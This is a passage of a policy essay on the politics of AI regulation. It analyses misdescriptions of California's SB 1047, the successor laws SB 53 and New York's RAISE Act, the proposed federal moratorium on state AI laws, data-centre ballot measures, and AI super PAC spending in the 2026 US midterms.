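The people who publicly misdescribed SB 1047 were mostly not laypeople. They included a leading computer scientist, university researchers, investors and a business association. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer signed a fourteen-page letter that cited the bill section by section but misstated the definition of a developer.

Some of them had a financial interest in the outcome. Li had founded an AI start-up that had raised $230 million, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in many AI companies. Those interests are a reason to check their claims carefully, but they don't prove that anyone was lying. Li may have misunderstood a clause that had confused lawyers.

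Supporters also made mistakes. Wiener called the ambiguous shutdown clause crystal clear. He also wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but under the June text, an imminent threat to public safety was enough for a court order.

The errors also continued after the bill failed. In 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, an article introducing an interview with Wiener, described SB 1047 as making companies liable for "any harms" their models caused. The bill's final text allowed penalties only when a developer had broken its rules.

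A simpler name would probably not have prevented most of this. The title already included "frontier" and "safe", and the cost threshold took one sentence to explain. The Chamber's question didn't mention the threshold, so respondents hadn't overlooked it. How easily the public can understand a contested bill depends partly on whether opponents describe it accurately, which its drafters can't control.

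### What survived in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, almost the same as for SB 1047. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No general duty of care; large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
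| False statements | Existing law on false documents | Civil penalties, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop models the developer controls | No requirement |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with training costs above $100 million, or fine-tuning costs above $10 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
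| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 dropped two of the four disputed points, the general safety standard and the shutdown requirement. It did not bring back the penalty of perjury, and it explicitly protects honest mistakes. It largely settled the argument about start-ups by basing the heaviest duties on revenue, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A young company with a huge training budget but few sales is exempt from those duties. It must still publish basic information about its models, because that duty applies to all frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

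New York followed a similar path with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed that prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53, with the same revenue threshold. Like SB 53, the amended act does not require a shutdown switch. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added an oversight office.

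The measures that survived, such as incident reports and whistleblower protection, are among the easiest to explain, but they also cost companies little. Either quality could explain why they survived. Outside audits help to separate the two explanations. Voters could easily understand that "an independent expert checks the company's safety work every year", yet legislators removed audits from an earlier version of SB 53. New York legislators also gave up an easily understood measure, a prohibition on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Both measures would have constrained developers more than disclosure does.

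## The political record of AI proposals in 2025 and 2026

By November 2026, candidates for governor were campaigning on data centres, and dozens of towns were voting on whether to allow them. If public understanding helps a proposal succeed, AI proposals that are easy to understand should have done better in 2025 and 2026 than technical ones.

The table compares seven proposals. Its two middle columns are judgements from the proposals' wording, because nobody has tested whether voters understood them.

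| Proposal | How easy to understand | Bearing on loss of control | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Fairly easy, but "moratorium" could suggest a halt to AI | Indirect: it would have blocked state safety rules | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Local limits on data centres | Very easy | Weak | The side favouring limits won 40 of 41 contests |
| Statewide pauses on data centres | Easy | Weak | Several winning candidates for governor supported them |
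| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Disclosure is easy, the thresholds are technical | Direct but light | Both became law |
| "Voluntary framework" for federal access to models | The name is easy, the practice is not | Fairly direct | In use since June 2026 |
| Antitrust waiver for safety talks | Hard | Fairly direct | Requested by Amodei; many experts oppose it |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Easy as a ban, harder as a conditional one | Direct | Not law, though one supporter won a Senate seat |

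Voters gave their clearest approval to the proposals least related to controlling AI systems. None of the more technical measures that took effect went to a popular vote.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. This is a form of preemption, in which a federal law stops states from making or enforcing laws on a subject. Politicians and reporters called the proposed ban a moratorium, a word that safety campaigners use for a halt to AI development. Someone who wanted AI development to slow down and heard only "AI moratorium" might have supported a measure that removed limits on AI.

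No pollster appears to have tested for that mistake, but one poll shows how much the description mattered. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% of the 1,022 voters surveyed by Echelon Insights opposed putting a ten-year preemption of state AI rules in the budget bill. But 81% agreed with a statement that called AI exciting but risky and said "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

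The 81% is a poor measure of opposition, because few people would say they favour forcing anyone onto the sidelines. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, was also leading a coalition of 77 organisations against the provision. The 59% is a better measure, and Republicans opposed the provision too, by 50% to 31%.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was among senators. A compromise had just collapsed, and Ted Cruz, the provision's leading supporter, voted with the majority once the provision was certain to fail. State attorneys general and governors from both parties had also objected to losing their powers, and would have done so regardless of how well the public understood the bill. Public opinion may have contributed to the defeat, but the vote doesn't show how much.

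In December 2025, after Congress had declined to add preemption to a defence bill, President Trump signed an executive order, which didn't need a vote in Congress. The order couldn't repeal state AI laws, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

The industry's preferred description also changed. Leading the Future, the largest political group funded by AI investors, asks for a single national standard. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described such groups' aim as blocking state AI rules. Both descriptions fit a national law that overrides stricter state laws, but they would probably poll very differently.

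The public wants federal action. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's early 2026 survey, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to lead on AI regulation. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both to regulate. People who favour a "national standard" may therefore expect it to add to state laws rather than replace them. A pollster could test this by telling half of a sample that the standard would cancel their state's AI laws, then comparing support in the two halves.

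### A voluntary framework and a request to slow down

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

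Participation is voluntary under the order's text but may not be in practice, because a company that has watched a rival lose its best models for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to volunteer. Voters can't easily learn more, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

The framework also fits poorly with the theory of quiet politics, which predicts that business usually wins when few people are following an issue. Officials restricted two of the largest AI companies with little public debate. Export-control law already gave them the power to do this, so they needed neither a new statute nor public support. A later administration could drop the framework with just as little debate.

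The framework applies to the release of models and leaves the pace of training to the companies. Some of their leaders and employees were asking for help to slow down. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let competing companies discuss safety without breaking competition law. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement.

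Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. An antitrust exemption is hard to explain to the public, and a clear explanation might not help, because people who already distrust AI companies would learn that the companies want permission to make agreements with their competitors.

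### Data centres on the ballot

Data centres are much easier to picture. On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local contests about them, and the side that wanted limits won 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 27 successful measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and 12 partial bans. In another 13 contests, voters rejected proposals to support or ease construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for some large developments.

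These results came from places where the subject was already contentious enough to reach the ballot, so 40 out of 41 doesn't measure national opinion. In national polls from the summer and autumn, opposition to a local data centre still ranged from 61% to 76%. Democratic and Republican areas voted much alike on the measures, according to the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

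Some of the measures contained a technical threshold. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that four Ohio towns banned only data centres using more than 25 megawatts. One of the largest projects, Meta's planned data centre in Piqua, also in Ohio, could use 1.4 gigawatts, or 56 times as much. A measure can therefore win with a numerical limit like the one in SB 1047, though nobody knows how many voters noticed the number.

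News reports were imprecise about some of these details. Trapnell lists five outright bans in Ohio, whereas Bonatesta counts three. Survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), write that voters approved limits in 40 of 41 cases, although in 13 of those cases voters rejected proposals to help developers. That mistake is harmless, since opponents of data centres won either way. Confusing a 25-megawatt limit with a total ban matters more, because a small firm could still build under the limit.

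PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat the incumbent, Greg Abbott, after campaigning for a moratorium on them. The moratorium would last until legislators passed rules on property rights, air, electricity and water (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Abbott had ordered a halt to data-centre permits in September, so the two candidates were closer on the issue than their campaigns suggested.

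Hinojosa's moratorium is a conditional pause, much like the ones AI safety campaigners want. Its success suggests that voters don't automatically reject conditional pauses. But a legislature can meet her conditions by passing laws in a session that ends in mid-2027. The Statement on Superintelligence requires scientific agreement and public consent, which have no set date and nobody obvious to judge whether they have been met. This difference may matter more than whether a proposal is called a "pause", "ban" or "moratorium".

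### What data-centre opponents object to

Few opponents of local data centres appear to have been thinking about AI systems escaping human control. In the Massachusetts researchers' survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, opponents explained their reasons in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers and quality of life, including noise, in 15%.

Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek panel that people in focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When he told them that data centres also support satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well and asked why more data centres were needed. Their reply was reasonable, because Buchanan had explained what existing data centres do and the dispute was about new ones. The exchange is therefore not clearly another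 failure of the deficit model.

On the same panel, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, described a broader complaint among voters, that the world was moving faster and was "less and less in their control". Alignment researchers use "control" to mean people's ability to direct or stop an AI system. Blocking a data centre gives a town some of the control Mamo described, but almost no ability to direct or stop AI systems.

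Restrictions on data centres could still slow frontier training if they became common enough, because training needs enormous amounts of computing power. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. But a company that can't build in one state may build in another or abroad. Local bans also apply equally to data centres that train dangerous models and those that store photographs, and they don't require safety tests, incident reports or shutdown plans.

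### Money in the midterms

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, taking at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the campaign. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

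Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave the same amount with his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic is an important backer. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections, and that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

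Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about the subject could have chosen either man.

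The networks spent far less after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sataua gives the results for some of the closest of these races.

| Race | Network and candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
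| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $0.27 million | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $0.26 million | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th district | Public First, for Scott Singer (Republican) | $0.86 million | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $0.59 million | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |

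About 95% of Leading the Future's money in these races went to losing candidates, nearly all of it to Graham. Public First also put most of its money behind a losing candidate. In Florida, where the two networks opposed each other, the safety-minded network's candidate lost. The results followed party more closely than position on AI. Three of the four Republicans lost, whichever network supported them.

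Both camps had an interest in how people interpreted the results. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It didn't judge its own defeats by the same standard. On the industry's side, Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future launched with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million.

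Groups like these can also claim success by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group that Sledge says the AI super PACs used as a model. Fairshake claimed to have picked winners in about 92% of its races. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56%. White found that AI super PACs also won all their safe races, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

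### What the advertisements talked about

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks paid for advertisements in nearly 50 races, but that the advertisements largely avoided AI. They would have taught voters little about preemption or safety testing, so the results of those races can't show whether arguments about AI policy persuade anyone.

Smaller groups did campaign on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which supports regulation, attacked candidates of both parties over AI in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California, and the Democratic group Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans in four states. Some candidates gave their opponents simple labels. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers". In South Carolina, Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about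 data centres than the cost of living.

Politicians had simplified a hard issue, as William Jennings Bryan did with the gold standard. The slogans mentioned a building and a person but not frontier models.

Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, was an exception. Curi reports that El-Sayed wanted a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. He also called AI the most important issue of the campaign and tied it to jobs and prices. His victory shows that a candidate can support such a ban and win in a good year for his party, but it doesn't show that the ban won him votes.

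Poll results differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In Cygnal's post-election poll, 1% of voters said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

The two results are more compatible than they look because the first poll had respondents weigh AI against every other issue, much as in a MaxDiff survey, while the second asked about AI and data centres directly. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill could call it a major factor and still name the cost of living as the main one. The 1% is probably the better guide to how many votes AI would move by itself. But voters can strongly want regulation without choosing a candidate because of it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, AI companies and data centres ranked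 alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### Why the elections can't isolate legibility

Democrats had several advantages unrelated to AI. In *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, Garofalo (2026) lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses for a president's party, although he thinks data centres also mattered. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) cautions that statewide victories rarely depend on one issue.

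The final result of a race doesn't show how much advertisements about data centres affected it. Suppose a Republican senator won by nine points last time. This year a national swing moves the margin eight points towards the Democrats, the advertisements move it two more, and the senator loses by one. The advertisements decided the race, but the swing accounted for eight of the ten points, and an observer would see only the total. Comparing the race with others that had no such advertisements doesn't solve the problem, because campaigns choose where to run them.

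Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offers a more systematic comparison. Of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats, 13 had records that the magazine rated as favourable to AI. This would suggest that supporting AI hurt them only if the share was lower among Republicans who kept similar seats. Newsweek also found that the parties' average positions were close on four of its five AI topics and far apart only on data centres. Votes against data centres are therefore often hard to distinguish from votes against Republicans.

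Campaign money and the candidates themselves also make the results harder to interpret. Elon Musk gave more than $400 million during the campaign, over five times what all the AI super PACs spent. In Ohio, the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to stop Brown, who won. Ohioans already knew Brown as a former senator, so it is impossible to know how he would have done with the same slogans but without that history.

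The local ballot measures avoid some of these problems because people voted on a proposal instead of a candidate. But all of them concerned data centres or similar developments. To test legibility, researchers would need a technical AI measure on the same ballot, such as mandatory audits of frontier models, so that they could compare how the same voters responded to each.

### A way in or a substitute

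Supporters of AI regulation can see the data-centre revolt as the start of a wider backlash against AI. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called it "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". El-Sayed supported both a local data-centre moratorium and federal regulation. Voters who have organised against an AI company's data centre may be more willing to listen to arguments about its models, and politicians who have already opposed the industry have less to lose by voting for safety rules. The Massachusetts researchers argue that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to take up AI regulation in the new Congress.

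Regulating data centres could instead become a substitute for safety policy. Legislators can answer most of the complaints by charging data centres more for electricity, protecting water supplies or ending tax breaks. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, has called for an end to the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres. None of these measures affects which models a company trains. If Texas passes the laws that Hinojosa wants, her moratorium will end with no new rule on frontier models, and legislators will be able to say that they have acted on AI.

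Companies might prefer that bargain. Paying for a power station is expensive, but it doesn't require them to delay a model or let inspectors in.

The Annenberg surveys provide a rough test of both ideas. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between late winter and summer 2026, while the share of people who wanted more AI regulation hardly changed. That share should have risen if anger about data centres was quickly turning into demand for AI regulation, and fallen if the anger was replacing that demand. The two opinions seem to have been largely separate in those months.

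Legislatures may behave differently from the public because they only have time to pass a limited number of bills on one subject. The 2027 state sessions will give better evidence of whether they do. Texas, Georgia and Maine will have new governors who called for pauses on data centres, and their legislators will have to decide whether to propose rules only for data centres or also for frontier models.
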